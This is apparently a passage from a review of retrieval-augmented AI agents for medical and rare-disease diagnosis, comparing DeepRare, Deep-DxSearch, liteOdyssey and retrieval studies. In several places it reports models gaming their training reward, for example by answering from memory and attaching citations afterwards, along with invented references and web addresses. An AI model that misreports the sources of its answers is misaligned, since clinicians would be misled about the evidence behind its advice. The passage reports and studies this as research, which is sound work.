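DeepRare's top-1 accuracy averaged 57.18% on seven public collections of rare-disease cases, with only HPO terms as input. The next best method, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, reached 33.39%, but without access to DeepRare's tools or old cases. Results ranged from 29% on patients from a Boston hospital to 73% on cases researchers had uploaded to a database of metabolic diseases.

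Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians, each with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases, on 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. DeepRare's first choice was correct in 64.4% of cases, compared with an average of 54.6% for the physicians, who could use search engines but not AI. The correct diagnosis was among DeepRare's first five choices in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the physicians. However, the physicians could list fewer than five diagnoses when they felt confident, which may have lowered their top-5 score.

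The comparison also differed greatly from an ordinary consultation. The physicians saw only a list of HPO terms, averaging four per patient in the hospital's records, and could not examine patients or ask them questions. DeepRare's case bank includes 4,845 earlier cases from the same hospital. The result supports the claim that DeepRare is better at diagnosing from a short list of findings, but it is much weaker evidence of who would do better in a clinic. An outside commentator in BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) welcomed the design but considered its clinical impact unproven.

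The paper's abstract also reports 95.4% agreement with experts on the system's "reasoning chains", but the experts judged only the references. Ten physicians checked the references for 180 cases, three to a case, and counted a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's diagnosis. On average, 95.4% of the references in a case passed. The failures included invented web addresses and pages about the wrong disease. DeepRare tests its links before it answers, but only to see whether a page loads, so a working link to an irrelevant page gets through.

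A reference here may not be a publication, either. In the case of the newborn with high ammonia, only two of the 11 listed references were medical literature. The others were similar patients, output from a diagnostic program and, in three instances, a language model's own suggestions. The text also cited references 12 to 15, which were not in the list. This case was one of the paper's chosen examples of failure, so it may be worse than usual, but it shows why a reader should check what kind of source a citation leads to.

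How much the second look at each diagnosis contributes is unclear. The team compared the model alone with versions that added parts of the system, but the published tables never separate reflection from the search tools:

| Cases | Model alone | With similar cases | With search tools and reflection | Full DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS (88 German outpatients) | 47.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
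| LIRICAL (370 published cases) | 31.1% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
| MME (40 published cases) | 2.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| RAMEDIS (624 uploaded cases) | 35.5% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 73.2% |
| Xinhua (153 patients, diseases absent from the case bank) | 26.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

*Top-1 accuracy. The Xinhua row uses DeepSeek-V3 and the others GPT-4o.*

In RAMEDIS, the largest group, nearly all of the gain came from finding similar old cases. The search tools and reflection added only about three more points, and without the old cases they lowered top-5 accuracy from 61.1% to 55.4%. Either the searches brought in misleading material or the model rejected some correct diagnoses on reflection, but the tables don't show which.

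The Xinhua row is the fairest test of the search loop, because DeepRare could not find an earlier patient with the same disease. In that row, search and reflection added 6.5 points to the score from similar cases alone. That gain is useful, but much smaller than DeepRare's lead of almost 24 points over Claude.

### The three designs compared

| | i-MedRAG | PubMed Reasoner | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
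| **What triggers the next query** | The start of another round | A fault in the current search terms | A new candidate diagnosis, or the rejection of every candidate |
| **What it remembers** | Queries and their answers, without the passages | Earlier queries, then the evidence it extracts | Page summaries, similar cases, program results and proposed diagnoses |
| **What ends the search** | Completion of all *m* rounds | For queries, no further improvement or a maximum number of rounds; for reading, sufficient evidence, the token budget or the last of the selected papers | At least one surviving diagnosis, with no maximum number of passes |
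| **Main weakness** | It spends the same number of queries on easy and hard questions | It can't revise the query after it starts reading | One plausible wrong diagnosis can end the search |

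## Can a model be trained to search better?

Researchers can train the model with reinforcement learning rather than rely on a written prompt alone. The model attempts whole searches on practice cases, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Models trained this way tend to search more, and they do much better on cases like the ones they practiced on. Their advantage has been much smaller on patients from an unfamiliar hospital, and a good part of it comes from looking up past patients rather than papers.

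The model makes several attempts at each practice case, from first action to final diagnosis. A program scores each attempt and compares this score, called the reward, with the average for that case. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce examples, reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write out an ideal search. The risk is that the model learns whatever behavior increases the reward, even if its designers didn't intend it.

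### How Deep-DxSearch earns its reward

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, describe Deep-DxSearch, a diagnostic agent from a team that overlaps with DeepRare's. It can take five actions:

- **Reason:** think through the evidence so far.
- **Look up:** get the typical symptoms of up to ten diseases from a guide that covers 16,371.
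- **Match:** submit a list of symptoms and receive similar patients from a bank of about 155,000 records.
- **Search:** send free-text queries to a collection of PubMed articles, Wikipedia entries or textbooks.
- **Diagnose:** finish with up to five diagnoses.

The prompt allows one lookup, three matches and two searches per case. Each search can contain up to three queries, so the limit on literature queries is six. The program doesn't seem to enforce all of these limits, since the model makes two lookups in the paper's worked example.

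In that example, a 58-year-old man has had worsening muscle weakness, a drooping eyelid and numbness in his hands and feet for six months. The model's first search for similar patients returned people with nerve disorders such as Guillain-Barré syndrome. For the second search, it added the protein in his urine, which it had left out, and his inflamed muscles. One of the patients returned had lupus. The model then looked up lupus and searched the literature for a link with drooping eyelids. It ranked lupus, the correct diagnosis, second, behind dermatomyositis. The model found the lead by improving its list of symptoms and used the literature search only to follow it up.

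During training, the program knows the true diagnosis and calculates the reward like this, cutting off anything below 0 or above 1:

```
reward    = format × variety × (w1 × match + w2 × search + w3 × diagnosis)
diagnosis = 0.2 + 0.6 × similarity + match
```

*Format* is 1 if the attempt follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't, so a single formatting error reduces the whole reward to zero. *Variety* is normally 1 but falls if the same sequence of actions becomes too common. *Match* is 0.5 if the model finds a patient with the true disease, minus 0.1 for every match it makes, and drops to zero if the model resubmits nearly the same symptoms. *Search* depends on how many words of the true diagnosis appear among the diseases retrieved. *Similarity* depends on how closely the final diagnosis agrees with the true one.

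Suppose the model makes three attempts at one case near the end of training, when the weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4:

| Attempt | Match | Search | Diagnosis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matches, one of which finds the disease; search also finds it; correct diagnosis | 0.3 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.83 |
| The same retrieval, but a completely wrong diagnosis | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| No retrieval; correct diagnosis from memory | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

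The average reward is 0.58, so training would make the first kind of attempt more likely and the third less likely, and would hardly change the second. A wrong diagnosis after successful retrieval receives almost twice the reward of a correct one from memory. This may be reasonable for a system whose users want to check its evidence. But longer searches after training are then partly a result of the reward, and don't prove that the cases needed them.

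The weights were different in the first three of the four training stages. The first stage put 90% of the weight on search, the second on match and the third on diagnosis. In the third stage, the correct answer from memory would have earned 0.72 and the wrong answer 0.52.

*Med-R³* (2025), which describes another medical model trained to retrieve and reason, argues that the credibility of retrieved documents is also very important in medicine. Deep-DxSearch's reward has no term for credibility, so a Wikipedia entry that names the right disease counts as much as a clinical trial that does.

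### How much the training adds

Zheng and colleagues trained Deep-DxSearch on three-quarters of the cases in five collections and tested it on the rest. On common diseases, giving GPT-4o the same corpus raised its top-1 accuracy only from 18.8% to 24.0%, whereas Deep-DxSearch reached 42.2%. The team concludes that access to data is not enough unless the model also learns how to search it. However, Deep-DxSearch ran on a different model, Google's MedGemma-27B, and had been trained on cases from the same sources as the test cases. Besides search skills, such training can teach a model which diseases are common in a collection and how its labels are worded.

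A fairer comparison uses the same model with the same tools before and after training. On MedDialog, a collection of online consultations, a small Qwen model scored 9.0% alone, 19.6% with the tools and 49.3% after training. On rare-disease cases from Xinhua Hospital, which were kept out of training, the corresponding scores for a medical model called Baichuan-M2 were 27.6%, 35.8% and 39.3%. Training added about 30 points on MedDialog, a source used in training, but only 3.5 on the Xinhua cases. The comparison isn't exact because the models differ, but the size of the gap suggests that much of what the models learned was specific to their training material.

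The lead over rival systems also shrank on unfamiliar sources. The MedGemma version scored 46.3% on the Xinhua patients, compared with 45.1% for MAC, in which several copies of a model simulate a consultation. On a set of common diseases also new to it, the MedGemma version led the next best system by 5.8 points. The Xinhua test wasn't entirely unfamiliar, because the agent could search about 5,000 other cases from the hospital while it worked.

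Still, reinforcement learning transferred better than copying examples did. Supervised fine-tuning cut the Xinhua score of Llama-3.1-8B from 17.5% to 9.6%.

### Old patients helped more than papers

When Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the corpus one after another, the literature collection, which includes Wikipedia and textbooks, turned out to matter less than the patient bank:

| Part removed | Loss on common diseases | Loss on rare diseases |
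|---|---|---|
| Literature collection | 3.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Disease guidelines | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Patient matching | 5.5 points | 4.1 points |

A separate table in the paper gives much larger losses for rare diseases, with 8.3 points for literature search together with its summaries and 17.5 for patient matching. The size of the effects is therefore uncertain, but matching had the larger effect in both tables. Literature search was also the slowest part of the system, taking 12.6 of the 32 seconds the agent spent on a case, about twice as long as matching.

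Some of the benefit from past patients' records may come from near-duplicates. The team tested this by hiding records that closely resembled the current patient's, and calls the effect of hiding the closest ones negligible, which is roughly true for most of the collections. But on RareBench, hiding the most similar 1.2% of records lowered top-1 accuracy from 71.4% to 64.3%. RareBench includes the RAMEDIS cases that DeepRare solved mainly by finding similar patients.

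### Paying only for the right answer

The simplest reward gives credit only for a correct answer, regardless of how the model searched. Zheng and colleagues trained a version with this reward to compare with their full system. Its attempts shrank to about three steps, while the full system's grew to more than 5.5. The full system was 13.7 points more accurate. If those steps are retrieval actions, the full system was already close to the six allowed by the prompt and might have searched for longer without that limit.

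The full system also wrote better queries. The share of cases in which its top 20 matches included a patient with the correct disease rose from 25.8% to 60.4%. This is the most direct evidence that training improved the searching itself, although these searches were of the patient bank, not the literature.

A model rewarded only for correct answers can also learn to cite sources without relying on them. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a small Qwen model to search guidelines, a database of medical facts and PubMed abstracts before answering exam questions. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of claims with a missing or unsupportive citation from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and attach references afterwards, and its accuracy fell by only 5 points when the researchers replaced the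 retrieved text with irrelevant material.

To fix this, the training gave credit for a correct answer only if a second model judged that the cited passages supported every claim. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy stayed at 75.1%. Accuracy dropped 17 points when this version was given irrelevant text, so it was evidently using what it retrieved. The reward also included a small penalty for each retrieval, to stop the model from retrieving passages until one happened to fit. Removing that penalty made little difference, which suggests that mildly penalizing queries does less for reliability than checking the citations.

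Evidence from outside medicine supports the same conclusion. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared four ways of training an open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer general-knowledge questions from Wikipedia. At each step of the trained model's search, they also had the untrained model write the next query from the same history. Under three of the four methods, the trained model's queries found fewer of the needed documents than the untrained model's did. When training rewarded only the answer, the trained model's queries found 37.2%, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model. A model can therefore get better at answering without getting better at writing queries.

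The library a model searches during training also affects how well it learns. The standard Wikipedia collection lacked documents needed for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. With the answer-only reward, the model still answered about half of those questions correctly at least once, presumably from memory, and was rewarded for searches that could not have worked. Adding the missing documents improved the final scores by 2 to 6 points, about as much as the choice of training method did. A medical agent could have the same problem if its library didn't cover some of the diseases in its practice cases.

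### Query limits during training

A model also learns its search habits under the limit set during training. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, raised that limit as they trained an agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests, consults specialists and searches the literature. They allowed it one literature search per case at first and three by the end, and also let it ask more questions and order more tests. The agent searched in 53.2% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 93.0% after reinforcement learning, and its accuracy rose from 24.7% to 37.1%.

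This can't be attributed to the extra searches, because the agent also learned to collect far more test results. GPT-5 searched in only 63.2% of the same cases and diagnosed 54.2% correctly. There is also little evidence that raising the limits gradually mattered. Among variants that already lacked another part of the training method, removing the gradual increase lowered accuracy on the solvable cases from 40.9% to 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

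Zhao, Ding and colleagues provide a cleaner test, though again on Wikipedia questions and not medical ones. They trained the model with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns and tested each version under all four. A turn could contain several queries. These are the average scores with the answer-only reward:

| Limit in training | Tested at 4 turns | Tested at 8 | Tested at 16 | Tested at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
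| 4 turns | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.3% | 49.5% |
| 8 turns | 21.0% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| 16 turns | 36.0% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| 32 turns | 22.1% | 39.1% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

Raising the limit above the one used in training barely improved scores. The paper reports that the largest gain under any method was 0.3 points, though its detailed results include one of 0.5. Lowering the limit sometimes reduced scores sharply. The version trained with 8 turns normally searched about four times, and its score fell by more than half with a limit of 4, probably because it often ran out of turns before it had answered. A model trained with another method searched only once or twice, and its score did not fall under the tighter limit.

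A team that lowers an agent's limit to save money should therefore check how many queries the agent normally makes.

The table is also weak evidence that training with a low limit is best. Scores were lower at higher limits, which the paper attributes to unstable training on long searches. But the version trained with 16 turns did worse than the one trained with 32, so individual training runs may differ by several points for other reasons. Almost all of these questions can be answered within eight searches, which leaves little for a higher limit to improve. Diagnosing a patient with an unexplained illness may require more searches.

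### Rewriting the procedure instead of the model

Retraining changes millions or billions of a model's numbers, which no clinician can read. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) improved the model's written instructions instead of retraining it. The instructions for their agent, liteOdyssey, began as an expert's description of how to work up a rare disease. GPT-5.4 followed them on 50 practice cases, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 examined the failures and proposed changes to the text. A clinical expert accepted a change only if it made medical sense and did not worsen the results on the practice cases. Of 42 rounds, 17 led to changes.

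The finished procedure has eight phases. The model must search the literature again if its confidence is low or some of the patient's findings remain unexplained. Before answering, it must compare its leading diagnosis with rarer diseases that might fit better. DeepRare does not make this comparison once a candidate diagnosis survives, and premature closure was also common among Deep-DxSearch's failures on rare diseases.

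On 1,243 published cases, liteOdyssey's top-1 accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.4 alone. The gain was just as large for diseases that did not appear in the practice cases. To find out where it came from, Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time and scored the results with a slightly stricter match:

| Setup | LIRICAL (370 cases) | PhenoPacket Store (573 cases) | Hard-to-index diseases (150 cases) |
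|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 34.3% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| With a better prompt | 36.8% | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| With access to the sources | 44.9% | 48.7% | 30.7% |
| With the full procedure and its own tools | 55.9% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

A better prompt alone did little. Access to the sources produced most of the gain in the middle column, while the last step added more in the other two. That step introduced purpose-built tools along with the procedure, so its gain can't all be credited to the procedure. PubMed was only one of the five kinds of tool, and most of the others search databases of genes and inherited diseases.

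The gain was much smaller for real patients. The team adapted the procedure using 50 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network and ran it on GPT-5.3. Top-1 accuracy for all 515 patients rose from 16.7% to 20.4%, and the improvement was about the same without those 50. The network's patients are harder to diagnose, and the published cases may also have been easier because the databases draw on some of the same reports.

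The procedure is ordinary text, so other models can follow it without retraining. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, came within 2.4 points of GPT-5.4 on the PhenoPacket Store cases. But it sometimes repeated the same reasoning until it reached the computing limit without giving an answer.

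## Does retrieved literature improve clinical answers?

Researchers measure the effect of retrieval by giving a model the same questions with and without it. In these comparisons, retrieval improves medical answers a little on average, but the effect varies widely between models. Weaker models often gain several percentage points, while the strongest tend to gain nothing on exam questions and published cases, and sometimes do worse.

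A meta-analysis published in 2025 pooled earlier comparisons and found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favor of RAG (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). At that ratio, a model that gets 60% of questions right from memory would get about 67% right with retrieval. However, the pooled figure combines different tasks and libraries and necessarily comes from older models, so it is a poor guide to what retrieval adds to a current model.

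More recent results vary widely. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, using four search methods and four text collections, and gave each model the top five results. On multiple-choice questions, PubMed abstracts lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 82.8% to 80.9% and raised that of the larger Llama-3.1-70B from 86.4% to 86.9%. The larger model did almost as well with posts from Yahoo Answers, at 86.5%.

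On questions with free-text answers, the best library raised a model's average score by at most 1.18 points out of 100. That score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a better answer in different words might not score higher. The largest gains, almost six points for Llama-3.1-8B and seven for Llama-3.1-70B, came from using PubMed as the library for questions that experts had based on PubMed papers.

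Some other studies found more benefit. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared forty configurations on MedQA and found that retrieval from textbooks significantly improved accuracy. However, in *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare*, which also used textbooks (the 18 that come with MedQA), retrieval lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 4.36% and gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high no significant gain. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's score from 52.15% to 65.57%. Its developers caution that they knew what the questions would ask and could add sources to match, so the result may overstate how much retrieval helps with questions that aren't known in advance.

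### What happens between the search and the answer

Final scores can't explain why retrieval helps in one study and not in another. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) traced the evidence from search to final answer, and they revised the study in 2026 with newer models. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each question had a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain, with 1,924 facts in all.

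The program searched a library of PubMed articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, using the question itself as the query. It gave the top 16 passages to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models also answered every question without passages. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the passages and the 800 answers. Nine medical students compared each passage with each required fact and checked which passages the answers cited. The other nine experts, who were residents and clinical fellows, judged whether the answers were accurate and complete, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

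The search itself often failed to find the required facts. Only 21.8% of the passages contained any of them, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the required facts. Coverage was about half as high for exam questions (27.8%) as for patients' questions (53.6%), probably because an exam question describes a patient and leaves the reader to work out which disease to look up. An embedding search finds text that resembles the question, which may not answer it. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of this material in its answer.

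The models also chose badly from the passages they received. Only 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it failed to cite about half of the relevant passages it received. In one answer, it called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a cited study had used that dose, although the study had not examined safety. A third of Llama's references didn't come from the retrieved passages. The researchers looked up a sample of these references and could not confirm the existence of 77% of them.

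With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The drop for GPT-4o was 12 answers out of 200, and experts who judged the same statements agreed only moderately about which were factual. The effect on individual statements was smaller, at 1.6 points, because one false statement makes the whole answer count as wrong. This is fairly weak evidence that retrieval did harm, but it gives no sign that retrieval made the answers more accurate.

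Retrieval also affected what the models left out. When the search found evidence for required facts and GPT-4o cited it, coverage of those facts rose from 63.7% to 66.8%. When the search found no evidence for them, Llama's coverage fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. Llama had included some of these facts without retrieval and apparently dropped them because the retrieved passages didn't mention them. A reader would have trouble noticing this, because an answer with a missing warning can still look complete.

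Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute the small gains in their study mainly to models using evidence poorly, since changing the search method or library made little difference. Kim's results suggest another explanation. If all the methods search with the original question, they may miss the same facts, and the model would never receive them.

### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both failures. To improve the search, they had the model first write a draft answer with its reasoning, which the program used as the query. If the draft suggests sarcoidosis, for example, the search can find papers on it even if the question doesn't mention the disease. A wrong draft can misdirect the search, as happened when the model's draft diagnosed parvovirus in a child who had the infection ehrlichiosis.

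To remove irrelevant passages, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B as a filter on 3,200 passages that the experts had labeled. The filter checks whether each of the top 256 search results contains supporting evidence. The answering model receives up to 32 of the passages that pass, or none if they all fail. The filter makes many mistakes, scoring 0.62 on F1, a measure that combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected passages and equals 1 for a perfect filter. GPT-4o scored 0.44 without special training.

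The team tested the repaired system on 1,278 Clinical Challenges from the JAMA journals. Each describes a patient and offers four options for the diagnosis or next step. The models received the text but not the images.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 54.8% (−0.3) | 60.1% (+5.0) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5% | 64.8% (−0.7) | 69.0% (+3.5) |
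| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 71.0% (−2.2) | 75.1% (+2.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 80.4% (−5.0) | 84.4% (−1.0) |

*Accuracy on the JAMA cases. Changes from no retrieval, in percentage points, are calculated before rounding.*

Every model did better with repaired retrieval than with ordinary retrieval. Compared with no retrieval, the gain gets smaller down the table and becomes a small loss for GPT-5.4. The pattern was similar for nine models on 2,374 exam questions. Ordinary retrieval made six of them less accurate than no retrieval, while repaired retrieval made seven more accurate. The other two, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, were the most accurate without retrieval. Each lost a point, though GPT-5.4's loss could easily be due to chance. MedGemma-27B, a model adapted to medicine, gained 0.6 points, about as much as general models of similar ability.

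Most of the improvement came from better queries. On the exam questions, using the draft as the query raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 4.8 points, the filter alone raised it by 3.9, and the two together raised it by 6.6. For the 70B model, the corresponding gains were 2.4, 1.0 and 2.6. The draft isn't part of the model's input for the final answer, so it can help only through the passages it is used to retrieve.

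Searching only Wikipedia, or only textbooks and other medical references, lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases even with the repairs. Only the combined library improved results for every type of question. An agent with a narrow library, such as Dr. CaBot, could have a similar problem, although the journal abstracts it searches differ from both collections.

The largest gains came in a test on real patients' notes. The team gave the models notes from 2,019 dermatology consultations at Yale New Haven Health, with the doctors' assessments removed, and asked for a differential diagnosis. Repaired retrieval raised top-1 accuracy by 10.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, to 54.7%, and by 5.3 points for the 70B model, to 64.0%. The notes were never public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. But privacy restrictions kept GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 out of this test, and nobody knows whether a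 stronger model would also have improved.

Dermatologists also reviewed the smaller model's lists for 40 of these patients. At least one of the first three diagnoses was appropriate in 85.0% of cases with repaired retrieval, compared with 72.5% without retrieval. Despite this improvement, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of the 40 cases both with and without retrieval, though 40 patients are too few to rule out a modest effect on these misses.

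### Searching several times

All of these systems search once per question, while an agent can search again if the results are poor. *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) compared no search, single-round retrieval and an agentic system on 104 radiology questions, using 24 models that ranged from half a billion to more than 670 billion parameters.

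In the agentic system, a supervising agent assigns each answer option to a separate research agent, which searches the reference site Radiopaedia and rewrites its query if the results are poor. The system then combines the evidence for and against each option into a report, which the model being tested reads before it answers.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | No search | Single-round retrieval | Agentic retrieval |
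|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 55% | 59% | 71% |
| Ministral-8B | 8 | 47% | 51% | 66% |
| MedGemma-27B | 27 | 71% | 75% | 81% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 70 | 76% | 73% | 83% |
| Mistral Large | 123 | 72% | 74% | 81% |
| Qwen 3-235B | 235 | 84% | 82% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 76% | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| o3 | Undisclosed | 86% | 85% | 88% |

*A selection of the 24 models.*

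The paper's abstract gives average accuracies of 64% without search, 68% with single-round retrieval and 73% with the agentic system. The scores it lists for individual models average 67%, 68% and 74%. By those scores, single-round retrieval added less than two points and the agentic system added about six more.

The abstract also reports that models with more than 200 billion parameters changed by less than 2%. This fits three of the largest models in the table, but DeepSeek-V3 gained ten points, while DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size, lost two. R1 had been trained to reason at length and started six points higher, so how much a model can work out without retrieval may predict the benefit better than its size. But with only 104 questions, even V3's gain could be chance.

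Small models may also have gained from GPT-4o-mini's analysis, as well as from the searching. GPT-4o-mini wrote the sections of the report, so a 7-billion-parameter model received an analysis of every option along with the evidence. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the small model would do if it had to search and read the results itself.

A radiologist found that the retrieved material was relevant for 48 of the 104 questions (46%), under a strict rule that rejected any incorrect or off-topic content. On average, models answered correctly despite irrelevant material in 37% of cases. The share exceeded 40% for o3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3-235B, which evidently relied on knowledge from their training. A correct answer can therefore come with a cited report that did not contribute to it.

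### Why strong models gain less

Retrieval changes some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. Let *p* be a model's accuracy without retrieval, *f* the share of its wrong answers that retrieval fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that retrieval breaks. Then:

```
change in accuracy = (1 − p) × f − p × b
```

As *p* rises, there are fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to break. Retrieval stops improving overall accuracy when *p* reaches *f* / (*f* + *b*).

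The radiology results allow a rough estimate of both rates. On average, 14.6% of the questions went from wrong without search to right with the agentic system. Accuracy rose by about 7.5 points, so roughly 7% of the questions must have gone from right to wrong. Since the models started at 67% on average, retrieval corrected about 44% of the wrong answers and made about 11% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, a model with 55% accuracy would gain about 14 points, one with 80% would gain nothing, and one with 90% would lose five to six points.

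The actual rates differ between models. For example, o3 started at 86% and still gained two points. Strong models are probably better at ignoring bad passages, but their remaining mistakes are presumably harder to fix. The formula also helps explain Kim's repairs, since better queries should raise *f* and the filter should lower *b*.

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of the established medicine covered by exams and common libraries. To help such a model, a passage has to be more specific than what the model learned in training. Specific evidence is harder to find, while irrelevant passages are just as easy to find as before.

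Another possible explanation is that strong models had seen the test questions during training, which would inflate their scores without retrieval. The team checked whether the models could complete the public questions from their opening words or reproduce a hidden wrong option. Excluding the few suspicious questions did not materially change the effect of retrieval. These checks can miss subtler familiarity with the questions, but they make memorization less likely to explain the whole pattern.

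GPT-5.4 is the strongest model in these comparisons, but developers have since released better ones. Ordinary retrieval probably helps these newer models even less on similar questions.

### An agent without its literature tool

Few studies test a diagnostic agent with its literature search switched off. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It presents a diagnostic system that calculates probabilities outside the language model, and compares it with several older systems, including MEDDxAgent, which questions a simulated patient and then produces a differential diagnosis.

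In its recommended setup, MEDDxAgent works in three rounds. It asks five questions per round and can use two PubMed results and five worked examples chosen for their similarity to the case. Kesmen and colleagues also ran a version without PubMed. Both versions used GPT-5.4-nano, a small and inexpensive model, on three sets of 100 simulated patients:

| Test | Top-1 with retrieval | Top-1 without retrieval | Tokens per case, with and without |
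|---|---|---|---|
| DDxPlus, with the PatientSim simulator | 45% (35% to 55%) | 41% (31% to 51%) | 108,300 and 79,900 |
| DDxPlus, with MEDDxAgent's own simulator | 56% (46% to 66%) | 39% (30% to 49%) | 88,100 and 71,900 |
| AgentClinic-MedQA | 71% (62% to 80%) | 80% (72% to 88%) | 106,800 and 69,000 |

*95% confidence intervals in parentheses.*

Retrieval improved results on both DDxPlus tests and worsened them on the third test, while using 23% to 55% more tokens. The four-point gain and the nine-point loss could both be chance. The 17-point gain is less likely to be chance, but it may have little to do with PubMed, because the version without PubMed also received a fixed random set of examples instead of similar ones.

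DDxPlus contains only 49 diseases, so a similar example will often have the same diagnosis as the patient. The examples are a plausible source of the gain, since in earlier results Deep-DxSearch also lost more accuracy without its bank of past patients than without its literature collection. To separate the two effects, the team would have to turn off PubMed search without changing how it chooses examples.

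The agent scored lower with retrieval only on AgentClinic-MedQA, the test where it did best without retrieval. This fits the pattern for stronger models, although here the model was the same and the cases were easier for it. AgentClinic-MedQA is also based on licensing exam questions, so it is closer to the material on which retrieval has helped least.

### What exams rarely test

The main objection to these results is that they come from exams and published teaching cases, which mostly cover settled knowledge that appears many times in a model's training data. Doctors have more reason to search when a guideline has just changed, when their hospital has its own protocol, or when the answer depends on one particular study. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks they used rarely cover such questions.

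For new guidelines, the available evidence favors giving the model the text. In the hepatitis B study described earlier, this brought GPT-4's advice much closer to the guidelines. Stronger models also have room to improve, since GPT-5 sometimes chose superseded recommendations. Kim and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. But an agent that has to find the current guideline itself could miss it or find the old version first.

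Local protocols are a simpler argument for retrieval. If a hospital has never published its rules for giving a certain antibiotic, a model can't learn them from general training. They won't be in PubMed either, so this is a reason to connect the agent to the hospital's own documents rather than to raise its limit on literature queries.

Retrieval also helps more when the question is about what the literature contains. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) asked models to state the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses. Models with retrieval consistently and significantly outperformed models that reasoned from memory, while training on medical text made only a marginal difference. Search also doubled Dr. CaBot's rate of finding the paper behind a claim. Both tasks depend on particular publications, which even a strong model may recall poorly. Diagnosing a well-described patient depends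 more on general knowledge, which the model may not need to look up.

A doctor might also want sources even if they don't make the answer more accurate. In its guidance, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration emphasizes that clinicians should be able to review the basis for certain recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on automated advice. Retrieval can help with this only if the citations support the answer. In a sample of 27 JAMA cases, 36.3% of the retrieved passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited contained none of the facts needed to answer the question, even with both repairs. The share was 51.0% with ordinary retrieval.

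## How does accuracy change as more queries are allowed?

Accuracy usually rises over the first few queries and then levels off. On medical exam questions, most of the gain comes within two or three rounds of searching. Agents that piece an answer together from scattered papers or web pages can still benefit from 20 or more calls. Few medical studies vary only the query limit, and those that do use questions from exams or about treatments, not differential diagnosis.

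### A simple model of diminishing returns

A made-up example shows why the curve flattens. Suppose the library contains decisive evidence for 80% of cases, and each query has a 30% chance of finding it when it is there. After *n* queries, the agent has found the evidence in this share of cases:

```
share found = 0.8 × (1 − 0.7^n)
```

The term 0.7^n is the chance that all *n* queries miss evidence that is in the library. The first query finds the evidence in 24% of cases, the fifth adds about six percentage points, and the tenth adds about one. The total can't exceed 80%, however many queries are allowed, because the library doesn't contain the evidence for the other 20% of cases.

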